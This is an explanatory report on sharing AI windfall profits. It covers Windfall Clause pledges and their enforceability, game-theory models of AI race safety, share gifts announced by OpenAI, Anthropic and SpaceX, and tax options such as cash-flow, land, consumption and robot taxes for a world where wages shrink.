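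A better solution is to promise something other than money, because English courts are more willing to make a company hand over something unique, such as shares in a private firm, than to make it pay promised cash. The distributor's claim could also be a tradable security. Its market price would help a judge value the claim on the day of the breach, and its owners would have a reason to sue. But any part the distributor sold to investors would no longer fund good causes.

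### Whether investors would avoid signatories

A pledge could hurt a company long before any windfall if investors prefer rivals that have not signed. In the $5 trillion example, the pledge takes just under 10 per cent of profit. An investor who cared only about that outcome would want about 11 per cent more shares for the same money, which is a disadvantage for the company but not a crippling one. If the pledge took 50 per cent, the investor would want twice as many.

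O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in stock options or contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a set event occurs. The company could then sell new investors a class of shares with first claim on windfall profits. This protects new investors only by reducing what the distributor might receive. If a company has 80 shares subject to a 50 per cent pledge and sells ten exempt ones, the pledge falls to 44 per cent of total profit. A company that keeps selling exempt shares and uses the money to buy back the others would shrink the pledge to almost nothing. Giving the distributor ordinary shares on the day of signing, when they are cheap, would be safer because later investors could take them into account.

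If every AI company signed, none would be at a disadvantage, but getting them all to sign carries a legal risk. If companies publicly urged each other to sign, Britain's competition authority might treat this as an agreement to compete less. It could then fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the pledges would be void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely, but advises companies to avoid publicity and ask the regulator for an informal opinion. Avoiding publicity would, however, make the pledges less useful for reassuring the public.

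### Whether a pledge makes the race safer

Companies racing to build powerful AI may neglect safety to finish first. A pledge makes winning less profitable, so it might reduce that temptation. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an online essay, argues that it could have the opposite effect. Under a 50 per cent pledge, a chief executive who owns a tenth of a company would see their claim on its profits fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, but they may also direct the half that goes to charity. Many technology executives have strong and conflicting political views, so they might race harder to stop a rival from controlling trillions of dollars of "charitable" money.

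The essay's remedy is to name the recipients in advance. In O'Keefe and colleagues' designs, an independent distributor holds the money, which answers the objection if companies follow those designs. In practice, managers may influence how the recipient is set up. For example, the fund in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) is a company that Anthropic wholly owns.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to study how a pledge affects the race between AI firms. In the model, each firm has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1, and each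 losing firm gets some value too, because it would rather see a rival win than suffer a disaster.

Suppose one of two firms is 0.2 ahead in capability, and the follower values a rival's victory half as much as its own. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of 0.79, and winning would be worth 0.79 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than the 0.2 it gets by losing (half of 0.4). With the leader's safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

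A pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. The table applies the model's formulas to this example, assuming both firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 36% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Both firms gain from pledging because a smaller prize is worth more if they are more likely to survive to enjoy it. Bova and colleagues found that this holds in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. In their main example, with two firms that don't yet know who will lead, the average chance of disaster without a pledge is about 23 per cent. Each firm would agree to pledge the whole prize if it valued a donated dollar at roughly 60 cents or more. With five firms, the chance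 of disaster rises to about 45 per cent, and each would agree even if it valued a donated dollar at only 33 cents.

The benefit depends on how much firms pledge. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a firm with a $5 trillion profit would give away about 10 per cent of it, which barely reduces the danger in the table. A firm would have to give away far more to get the results that Bova and colleagues describe.

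The pledge's effect on safety also depends on who controls the money. The model assumes that winner and loser value donations equally. If the winning executive can spend the donations as freely as profits, and rivals dislike that as much as they dislike the executive spending profits, the pledge has no effect on safety. If rivals dislike it more, the race becomes more dangerous, which was the concern raised in the essay.

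Bova and colleagues also assume that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. They further assume that the pledge takes effect only when every competitor has signed, so a single refusal, perhaps by a laboratory in another country, would block it. A competition regulator would also be more likely to see pledges with this condition as a joint agreement.

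The firms must also expect the winner to pay. If they think the winner has a 50 per cent chance of escaping payment, a 71 per cent pledge has the effect of a 36 per cent pledge, and the chance of disaster in the example rises from zero to 47 per cent. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they knew their positions, but a firm with a big enough lead would gain by withdrawing because it can be fully safe without any pledge. In their main example, the leader is that far ahead about 56 per cent of the time.

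*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model, in which firms choose when to release AGI. It also finds that sharing the prize removes the incentive to release too early, but only if the losing firm receives part of it. The Windfall Clause would give the money to the public, and a contract that paid it to rivals would look a lot like a cartel.

### Checking a real pledge

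A pledge needs to cover mergers and moves abroad. After an ordinary merger, the surviving company takes over the old one's contracts, but a company that buys only the technology usually does not. A non-signatory could also buy the whole company, keep it as a subsidiary and move its research to a part of the group that the pledge doesn't bind. Lenders often protect themselves by requiring full repayment if the borrower changes hands. Before a windfall, a company owes nothing under its pledge, so the pledge should instead require any buyer to sign it.

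If a company moves abroad, the contract can still specify which country's contract law applies and which courts hear disputes. But the rules on what directors may give away depend on where the company is registered, and a court order is of little use in a country where the company has no assets.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue? | A named, independent recipient | "Humanity", or a fund that the company controls |
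| For what? | A defined sum or specific shares | "Best efforts", or damages for a speculative loss |
| Whose profits count? | Those of the parent and its whole group | Those of the company that signed |
| Who checks the figures? | An auditor whom the recipient chooses | The company |
| Who pays for a lawsuit? | The company, if it loses | The recipient, win or lose |
| What happens in a merger or sale? | The buyer must sign first | The contract has no rule |
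| What happens if the company moves abroad? | The same courts keep authority, and the company keeps assets within their reach | The new country's courts decide |
| Who can change the terms? | The company and the recipient together | The company's board alone |

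## Giving away shares instead of profits: what AI companies and founders have promised

Profit pledges are hard to enforce because companies sign them years before they owe anything. A company that promises shares has kept its promise once it hands them over. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, have all chosen shares since 2025.

If a company with 95 shares issues five new ones to a charity, the charity owns 5 per cent of the company and every other owner's stake shrinks by a twentieth. Investors call this dilution. It happens as soon as the shares are issued, whereas a company that signs the Windfall Clause gives up nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1 per cent of gross world product.

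The charity can also start spending before the company makes any profit, by selling shares to investors who expect profits later. Anthropic still earns far too little to owe anything under the Clause, but *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that the company was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. At that valuation, five per cent of its shares would be worth about $75 billion.

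A 5 per cent stake carries a claim on 5 per cent of profit at every level, while the Windfall Clause collects more than that only at very high profits. Leaving tax aside, O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule takes less than 5 per cent until profit reaches about 1.3 per cent of gross world product. That is $1.6 trillion a year in 2026, about six times what NVIDIA earns.

Shares can also lose their value. A charity that sells its shares early gets a known sum but gives up its claim on a later windfall. Keeping them is a kind of insurance against workers losing their income to AI, because the shares should be worth most if a few developers end up with that income. The insurance fails if many developers replace the same workers and competition eliminates their profits.

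### OpenAI swaps a ceiling for a stake

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limits belonged to the non-profit. The arrangement resembled Bostrom's proposal for a ceiling on profits, except that the excess would go to a charity instead of to everyone on Earth.

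In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the cap had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI abolished the cap that October. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares that pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

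As a simplified example of what the non-profit gained and lost, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all under a 100-fold cap, and had first claim on whatever the company paid out. They would have received the first $1 trillion.

| Total the company ever pays out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
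| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is better for the non-profit than the cap if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much worse if it earns a windfall. The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row, but OpenAI's announcement did not give the number of shares. Altman's argument fits the first row, since a company with many competitors might never reach the cap. But the cap was meant for outcomes like the last row, where the public gave up trillions of dollars.

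The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to other investors. The sale doesn't reduce the value of that stake if the buyers pay a fair price, because the company then has their cash.

OpenAI argued that the stake would give the Foundation money to spend before AGI arrives, and the Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to put a minimum of $1 billion into community programmes, AI resilience, the life sciences, and jobs and the economy within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That minimum is 0.8 per cent of the stake's $130 billion value at the recapitalisation. American law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would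 be $6.5 billion on a stake of that size.

### Anthropic's fund and its missing baseline

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a set baseline. Anthropic suggested that the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay specific groups of people directly, and said it could address problems such as AI disrupting workers' jobs. It ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

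Anthropic did not disclose the baseline. If it is the $965 billion valuation at which the company raised money in May, the first step comes at $1.45 trillion, and a value of $1.5 trillion has already passed it. But that value includes money that new investors had just paid in. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Without that money, the company's value has risen only about 43 per cent since May, which falls short of the first step, so the fund would get nothing extra. A rule based on the share price would avoid this problem, because selling new shares at a fair price doesn't raise the share price.

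The wording also doesn't specify whether the steps compound, with each one 50 per cent above the last, or whether each equals 50 per cent of the original baseline. The table shows the fund's stake if the board approves every addition and later share sales don't dilute it.

| Company's value | Steps compound | Steps count from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the baseline | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
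| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

If the 50 per cent steps compound, a tenfold rise passes five of them, because 1.5 multiplied by itself five times is 7.6 and a sixth time is 11.4. It passes 18 if each step is 50 per cent of the baseline, since a tenfold rise is an increase of 900 per cent. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the two readings differ by $2.6 trillion. Anthropic probably means the compounding version, since without compounding the fund would own more than the whole company after a 25-fold rise. But the board doesn't have to add anything, so Anthropic has proposed to guarantee only the first 5 per cent.

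The steps also create sudden jumps in what the fund receives, which O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets avoid. At each step, the fund receives 2 per cent of the entire company rather than 2 per cent of the latest gain. Around the $1.45 trillion mark, a tiny change in the share price could determine whether the fund receives $29 billion. Anthropic could reduce the problem by averaging its value over a year and adding shares in small amounts. It would also have to decide whether the fund keeps the extra shares if the value falls back.

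### Most of the "roughly 20 per cent" comes from individuals

Anthropic calculates that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points of that, and the rest comes mainly from the company's co-founders and employees. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, their part would be worth about $225 billion, three times as much as the fund. Fortune (2026) reported in June that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth.

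A founder can give away shares without diluting other shareholders, because the shares already exist. But each founder decides when to give and to whom, and usually no recipient could sue if the founder broke the promise. The causes they choose may overlap with the fund's or have nothing to do with AI. A government planning help for displaced workers should therefore not count on receiving a fifth of Anthropic's shares.

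### What the fund could pay each person

Endowments often spend about 4 per cent of their assets a year so that the money lasts. The table applies that rate to the fund's first 5 per cent, for 340 million Americans or eight billion people worldwide.

| | Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion | Anthropic worth $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly spending | $3 billion | $4 billion |
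| Per American | $8.82 | $11.76 |
| Per person on Earth | 38 cents | 50 cents |

Even a very valuable company cannot fund a basic income with a twentieth of its shares. If Anthropic's value rose to $10 trillion from a baseline of $1 trillion, the same calculation would give each American $176 a year with compounding steps, or $482 with steps counted from the baseline. Neither amount would replace a lost wage. But the fund could support a small group, since $3 billion a year would pay 100,000 people $30,000 each, so the choice of recipients matters more than the size of the stake.

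The fund would probably have to sell shares to raise money. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that gifts could come from share sales or, later, from cash dividends (ABC News, *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, 2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), who analyses Anthropic's stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, tells investors to expect no dividends. A fund that sells 4 per cent of its shares every year will own about a third fewer after ten years, although the remaining shares may be worth more.

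### A SpaceX share for every American child

Musk promised to give shares directly to individuals instead of through a fund. In October, the day after Anthropic's announcement, The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported his promise to give every child in America one SpaceX share the following year. In November he doubled the pledge to two shares per child, one from SpaceX and one from himself. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, put the total at $18 billion. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, announced a separate gift of more than two million shares, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX to Give One Share to Millions of US Children*.

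The shares would go into Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as investment accounts for children under 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and relatives and others can add up to $5,000 a year. Families generally cannot withdraw the money until the year the child turns 18, when the account starts to work much like a retirement account. Until then, the law as written allows the accounts to hold only low-fee funds that track an index of American shares, so a gift of one company's shares would need an exception or a change in the rule.

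Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* that SpaceX would give a share to each active account. This excludes children without an account, which a parent or guardian has to open. Tronco (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* that the two shares were worth about $255 at November's price. At that price, $18 billion covers about 70 million children, nearly everyone under 18 in the country. The gift will cost less if many families never open an account, and the children who miss out may be those whose parents have the least experience with investing. In early December, Musk said he hoped to distribute the first shares within a week or so, but SpaceX had not clarified by then whether unclaimed accounts count.

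SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which will dilute its investors immediately. Musk can't give his half until June 2027, when restrictions on selling his shares end, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026). Lin also quotes Musk as offering a share "every year", which would cost about $9 billion a year for 70 million children at the November price.

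The gift to each child is small. If $255 grew by 6 per cent a year after inflation, a newborn would have about $730 at 18. Children outside the United States get nothing, and neither do adults who lose their jobs to AI. Still, the child owns the share once it is in their account, so no later board can decide to spend the money on something else.

### Timing, secrecy and control

Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it published its plan to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused the company of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". The timing looks convenient, but announcing the fund after the sale would have been worse for investors, who would have bought shares without knowing about the dilution. Ritter thought the early announcement helped investors know what they were buying. It would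 have helped more if Anthropic had also published a baseline, because investors cannot easily price a commitment that might be anywhere between 5 and 41 per cent of the company.

Secrecy about recipients is a more serious problem. EconoTimes found that Anthropic had not named any recipients or set out a payment schedule. The fund is a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warned that payments outside ordinary charity could make the public benefit harder to judge. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it too abstract to assess. He advised the fund to support effective existing non-profits, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed that business skill would make them good at giving.

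Anthropic responds that a limited liability company can switch between forms of giving. This flexibility is an advantage if it wants to pay workers directly, because American charities may spend only on charitable purposes, and giving cash to every laid-off programmer might not qualify. But the company could stay flexible and still publish each payment. It has promised more details of the fund's governance and valuation steps, along with a public benefit report.

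Control is the hardest problem to fix. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares it holds are in effect shares that Anthropic owns in itself. Delaware law generally bars a company from voting such shares, and accountants exclude them from the count of shares outstanding. Other investors are therefore diluted only when the fund sells shares or gives them away. Unless the fund's rules forbid it, a later board could leave the shares unused or cancel them. By the tests for a profit pledge, a commitment is weaker when the company controls the recipient.

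The founders have a lot of power over that board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. If the 5 per cent gift goes to a general vote, they can approve it alone. They can also elect three of the seven directors. The other four answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and, Zinner notes, choose new trustees themselves. Those four could outvote the founders' three on whether to add 2 per cent to the fund, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

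Independent boards at other companies have struggled to use their formal powers. OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. Unilever nevertheless fired the brand's chief executive during a political dispute and later spun off its ice cream businesses (Fortune, 2026).

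A gift of shares can make such conflicts worse. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board but holds most of its own wealth in OpenAI shares. If the Foundation makes the company delay a profitable but risky model, it may have less to spend on curing diseases. It could reduce the conflict by selling shares and buying other investments, but it would then receive less of any windfall.

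## Choosing what to tax when wages shrink

Governments can tax companies that would never give away shares, but they collect much of their revenue from wages, which AGI could shrink as a share of income.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood estimate in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes supply 36 per cent of the total and individual income tax another 49 per cent, of which only about a fifth comes from business and investment income. In the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, social security contributions and personal income tax each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue.

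Governments also tax wages more heavily than other income. In the European Union, the average rate is 37 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on capital. At those rates, the government in the first section's toy economy would collect $300 from incomes before AI and $266 after a single AI seller had replaced $200 of wages, even though total income was still $1,000.

Growth may not fully make up for the tax revenue lost when wages shrink. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an EU in which machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, yet the government deficit widens by nearly 1 per cent of output. Most of the increase arises because about 4.5 per cent of income moves from labour to capital, where the tax rate is 17.4 points lower, so the government loses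 revenue worth 0.8 per cent of output.

That result assumes schools and hospitals grow as fast as people want them to. If governments froze public services at their present size, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 per cent of output. Bastani and colleagues calculate that services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, but that people would want them to grow by 11.3 per cent. Countries that rent their AI from abroad fare worse. If foreigners own all the new capital, the deficit widens even when services are frozen, because much of the new income leaves the country.

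Higher taxes on wages can't fill the gap for ever. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the longer paper behind their summary, Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a labour tax can raise. If *s* is the labour share and *e* is the percentage by which people cut their work when take-home pay falls by 1 per cent, the ceiling as a share of output is:

*s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*)

With *e* at 0.5, the most a labour tax can raise is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, and 18 per cent when the labour share is 20 per cent. American governments at all levels collect about 25 per cent of output. A labour tax could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, and raising close to the maximum would take tax rates of 80 or 90 per cent.

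### The candidates

| What the government taxes | Who ends up paying | What the tax discourages | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit | Shareholders, and partly workers and customers | Investments that barely pay | Booking profit abroad; deducting more interest |
| Cash flow or excess profit | Owners of firms that earn rent | Little, if the state shares losses | Claiming costs at home and booking revenue abroad |
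| Capital gains and wealth | Owners of assets | Saving, and selling assets | Never selling; low valuations; moving abroad |
| Consumption | Anyone who spends, including from old savings | Work, while wages matter; buying what people can make at home | Unrecorded sales; shopping abroad |
| Land | Whoever owns it when the tax is announced | Almost nothing | Low valuations; lobbying for exemptions |
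| Robots or automation | Firms that automate, and their customers | Labour-saving investment | Relabelling the machines |
| Compute or tokens | AI companies and their customers | Building data centres; using AI | Running models abroad or on private hardware |

Workers today bear part of a tax on corporate profit because companies respond by buying fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This effect would weaken if AI replaced workers instead of helping them. Shareholders would then bear more of the tax, though it could still reduce investment and raise prices.

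### The state as a silent partner

A cash-flow tax lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, and taxes everything the investment later brings in. If the deduction exceeds the company's income, the state applies the tax rate to the difference and pays the company that amount in cash. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the state puts up 40 per cent of every project and receives 40 per cent of the proceeds, like a partner with a share in the business but no say in running it.

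Suppose investors need a return of 10 per cent. The table compares a project that only just meets this target with one that earns a large rent.

| | Break-even project | Project with a rent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost today | $100 | $100 |
| State's contribution, through the tax refund | $40 | $40 |
| Investors' own money | $60 | $60 |
| Receipts next year | $110 | $165 |
| Tax | $44 | $66 |
| What investors keep | $66 | $99 |
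| Investors' return | 10% | 65% |

The break-even project still returns 10 per cent, so the tax gives investors no reason to cancel it. An ordinary 40 per cent tax on its $10 profit would leave them with $6, and they would invest elsewhere.

The same reasoning works at any tax rate. A project that costs *C* today and brings in *R* next year is worth *R* ÷ (1 + *r*) − *C* to investors who need a return of *r*. A cash-flow tax at rate *t* multiplies both the cost and the receipts by (1 − *t*), so it multiplies the project's value by (1 − *t*). A project worth nothing before the tax is still worth nothing after it. At a 40% rate, a project worth $50, like the second one in the table, is worth $30 to investors and $20 to the state.

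An excess-profits tax can achieve the same result without an upfront refund. The company deducts its $100 cost and a normal return of $10, then pays 40 per cent of the remaining $55. That comes to $22 next year, which is worth $20 today. But the government has to choose the normal return, and a safe power station needs a much lower one than a risky AI start-up.

Existing corporate taxes already roughly exempt a normal return, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, because companies can deduct both interest and the falling value of their equipment. If companies can write off equipment faster than it wears out, a project funded with borrowed money can receive a net subsidy. A proper cash-flow tax therefore allows no deduction for interest.

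### Where the partnership breaks down

The state has to share losses as well as gains. For example, ten start-ups might each spend $100, with nine failing and the tenth bringing in $1,100 a year later. Under a 40 per cent tax with full refunds, investors put in $600 of their own money and get back $660, which gives them the 10 per cent return they need. Without refunds, the state gives the nine failures nothing and takes 40 per cent of the winner's $1,000 profit, so investors get back $700 of the $1,000 they spent.

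A large company that ran all ten projects could deduct the nine losses from the successful project's income, so it would pay only $40 in tax and keep $1,060. A tax without refunds therefore favours a company such as Alphabet over a start-up with one product.

But refunds are hard to defend politically and tempt people to invent losses. If Anthropic could deduct all of the $895 billion it has committed to spend, the US Treasury would bear $224 billion of it under a 25 per cent cash-flow tax. The net cost would be smaller, because American suppliers would owe tax on the same money when they received it, but politicians would still have to justify the refunds. Governments could instead let companies carry losses forward with interest, but a company that closed could not use them.

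A profit tax can also fail because companies can move their profits abroad. A company might develop an AI system at home, deduct the cost, and then sell the rights cheaply to its own subsidiary in a country with no profit tax. The state has then paid its 40 per cent of the research cost, but the revenue goes to the subsidiary. Taxing sales where the customers live would make this harder, because a company can't relocate its customers. Treaties that set a minimum tax also reduce the gain from moving profits.

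The third problem is timing. If the government introduces its tax only after the tenth start-up has succeeded, it takes $440 of the $1,100 without having paid for any of the failures. The investors, who spent $1,000, are left with $660. This does no immediate damage, because the investors can't undo the investment, but the next investors will expect the same treatment.

A government that wants to tax an AI windfall this way should therefore pass the law before it knows who will earn the windfall. The Windfall Clause also sets its terms in advance, but it isn't a silent partner either, because it takes a share of profits without paying a share of losses.

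### Land and other fixed things

Land is the classic source of rent because nobody can make more of it. If buyers want a 5 per cent return, a plot that earns $100 a year sells for $2,000. If the government introduces a permanent tax of $80 a year, the owner keeps $20 and the price falls to $400. The present owner bears the whole loss, because later buyers pay the tax but also pay less for the land. The plot is as useful as before. The tax must apply to the site alone, because a tax on buildings discourages building.

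Land taxes raise limited revenue today, but Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on fixed assets to matter more if labour's share of income falls. Their examples of such assets include radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. Some of these assets are not completely fixed. For example, a heavy tax on rare earth deposits would discourage companies from searching for new ones.

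The same distinction applies to chips. A tax on each chip makes computing more expensive because the supplier can pass some of it on to buyers. A tax on the supplier's rent need not change the price, because a company already charging the most profitable price has no reason to raise it. Taxing NVIDIA's rent therefore looks more attractive than taxing its products, provided the tax leaves enough profit to reward research on future chips.

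### Wealth, and the argument over concentration

A yearly wealth tax is a poor way to tax economic rent. At 2 per cent, it takes two fifths of the income from an asset that earns 5 per cent, but only a tenth of the income from one that earns 20 per cent. It also requires someone to value private companies every year. A capital gains tax avoids that problem because it is due only when the owner sells, but rich owners can borrow against their shares and never sell. In the United States, the gain escapes income tax when they die.

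The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for heavy taxes on capital in the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They started from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate when owners can keep reinvesting it. In the past, they argued, this was limited because adding machines made workers relatively scarce, which raised wages and reduced the return on further machines. If AI and robots can do all the work, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and this limit disappears. People who save the most and have access to the best investments would then own a growing share of wealth.

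If a family's fortune grows by 8 per cent a year while total wealth grows by 6 per cent, the family's share of the total grows to about two and a half times its original size in 50 years. Trammell and Patel concluded that only a steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. They also concluded that countries would have to impose it together, since capital would otherwise move to wherever the tax was lowest.

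Each step is open to dispute. People may keep paying for human teachers, carers and performers, which would keep the labour share above zero. Returns could fall as capital becomes plentiful, for example because land or energy runs short. Owners also divide their fortunes among heirs or give them away, and Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of theirs. Together, these objections make concentration much less certain than it appears from the arithmetic, though they don't rule it out.

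Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing the return on capital because it penalises people for waiting to spend their money. At a 10 per cent return, $100 saved for 20 years grows to $673. If the government takes 40 per cent of each year's return, it grows to only $321. In their basic model, the government can always replace such a tax with a higher tax on spending and make at least one person better off without hurting anyone. They would tax the normal return on capital only if something prevented the government from taxing spending enough.

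Korinek and Lockwood's model measures welfare by what people consume and how much they work. A billionaire who reinvests every dollar consumes very little, but can still buy newspapers and fund campaigns. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, argues that taxes also help make an economic system legitimate, and that this may be why most countries tax dividends and capital gains against economists' advice.

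*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models the American economy and finds that the best policy for workers is to lower capital taxes during the transition. Under this policy, workers gain the equivalent of 0.7 per cent more consumption, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6 per cent. Someone who worries about concentrated power could reasonably give up the workers' gain to avoid the entrepreneurs' much larger one.

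### Spending

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work but people still do most of the consuming. They recommend that governments rely mainly on consumption taxes during this stage.

A consumption tax taxes spending from every source, including wages, profits and existing savings. Replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent, because taxes are a quarter of output and Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two thirds of output. For someone who will eventually spend everything, that rate is equivalent to a 27 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off levy of 27 per cent on present savings. The levy helps redistribution because the rich own most savings, but it also falls on retired people who already paid income tax on the money they saved.

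Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax alone is regressive. Equal cash payments can reverse this. At a rate of 37.5 per cent, a household that buys $20,000 of goods pays $7,500 in tax, and one that buys $200,000 pays $75,000. If each receives $10,000, the first gains $2,500 overall and the second loses $65,000. A government could also tax each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with spending.

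In Korinek and Lockwood's model, taxes could be set at almost any rate in a world without paid work, because they would no longer discourage people from working. Other limits would remain, including fraud, the cost of collection and the things people do for themselves. A tax on dishwashers, for example, encourages people to wash by hand, because the time that takes isn't taxed. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by taxing goods at different rates, perhaps with higher rates on digital services that are easy to monitor. Weinzierl doubts that varying the rates would be worth the trouble, and thinks they could stay fairly low if AI makes society very rich.

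Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, which is charged at each stage of production but refunds businesses for the tax on what they buy. The United States has no federal version, so it would have to create one.

### Robots

Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments should tax a robot that replaces a worker as they taxed the worker. Most economists who have studied the idea support a small tax, but for a different reason.

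*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can see only people's incomes, not their occupations. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, well-paid non-routine workers can cut their hours and collect the same benefits. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the groups, which makes cutting hours less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

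The recommended tax rate is 5.1 per cent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 per cent in the second decade and 0.6 per cent in the third. It then drops to zero, because by then the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired, and younger people can train for something else. Automation increases total tax revenue in this model, so the argument for the tax does not rely on replacing lost revenue. The schedule assumes that there will be non-routine jobs to train for, which AGI would put in doubt.

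Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculated the best tax rate on robots using estimates of how industrial robots changed wages at different income levels in the United States between 1990 and 2007, instead of a detailed model of jobs. Their April 2022 draft gives a rate of 4.28 per cent, and between 3.8 and 6.4 per cent under other assumptions. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports a range of 1 to 3.7 per cent for the published version.

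By Costinot and Werning's figures, Americans earned 245 times as much from work as companies spent on robots, so a 4.28 per cent tax on robots would raise less than two cents for every $100 of pay. The tax is meant to change wages before the government taxes them, rather than to raise revenue.

This purpose also limits the case for taxing AGI. Costinot and Werning show that the best robot tax is zero if robots lower everyone's wages by the same percentage, because the tax then can't narrow wage gaps. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) puts the best robot tax at zero in its main scenario for the United States.

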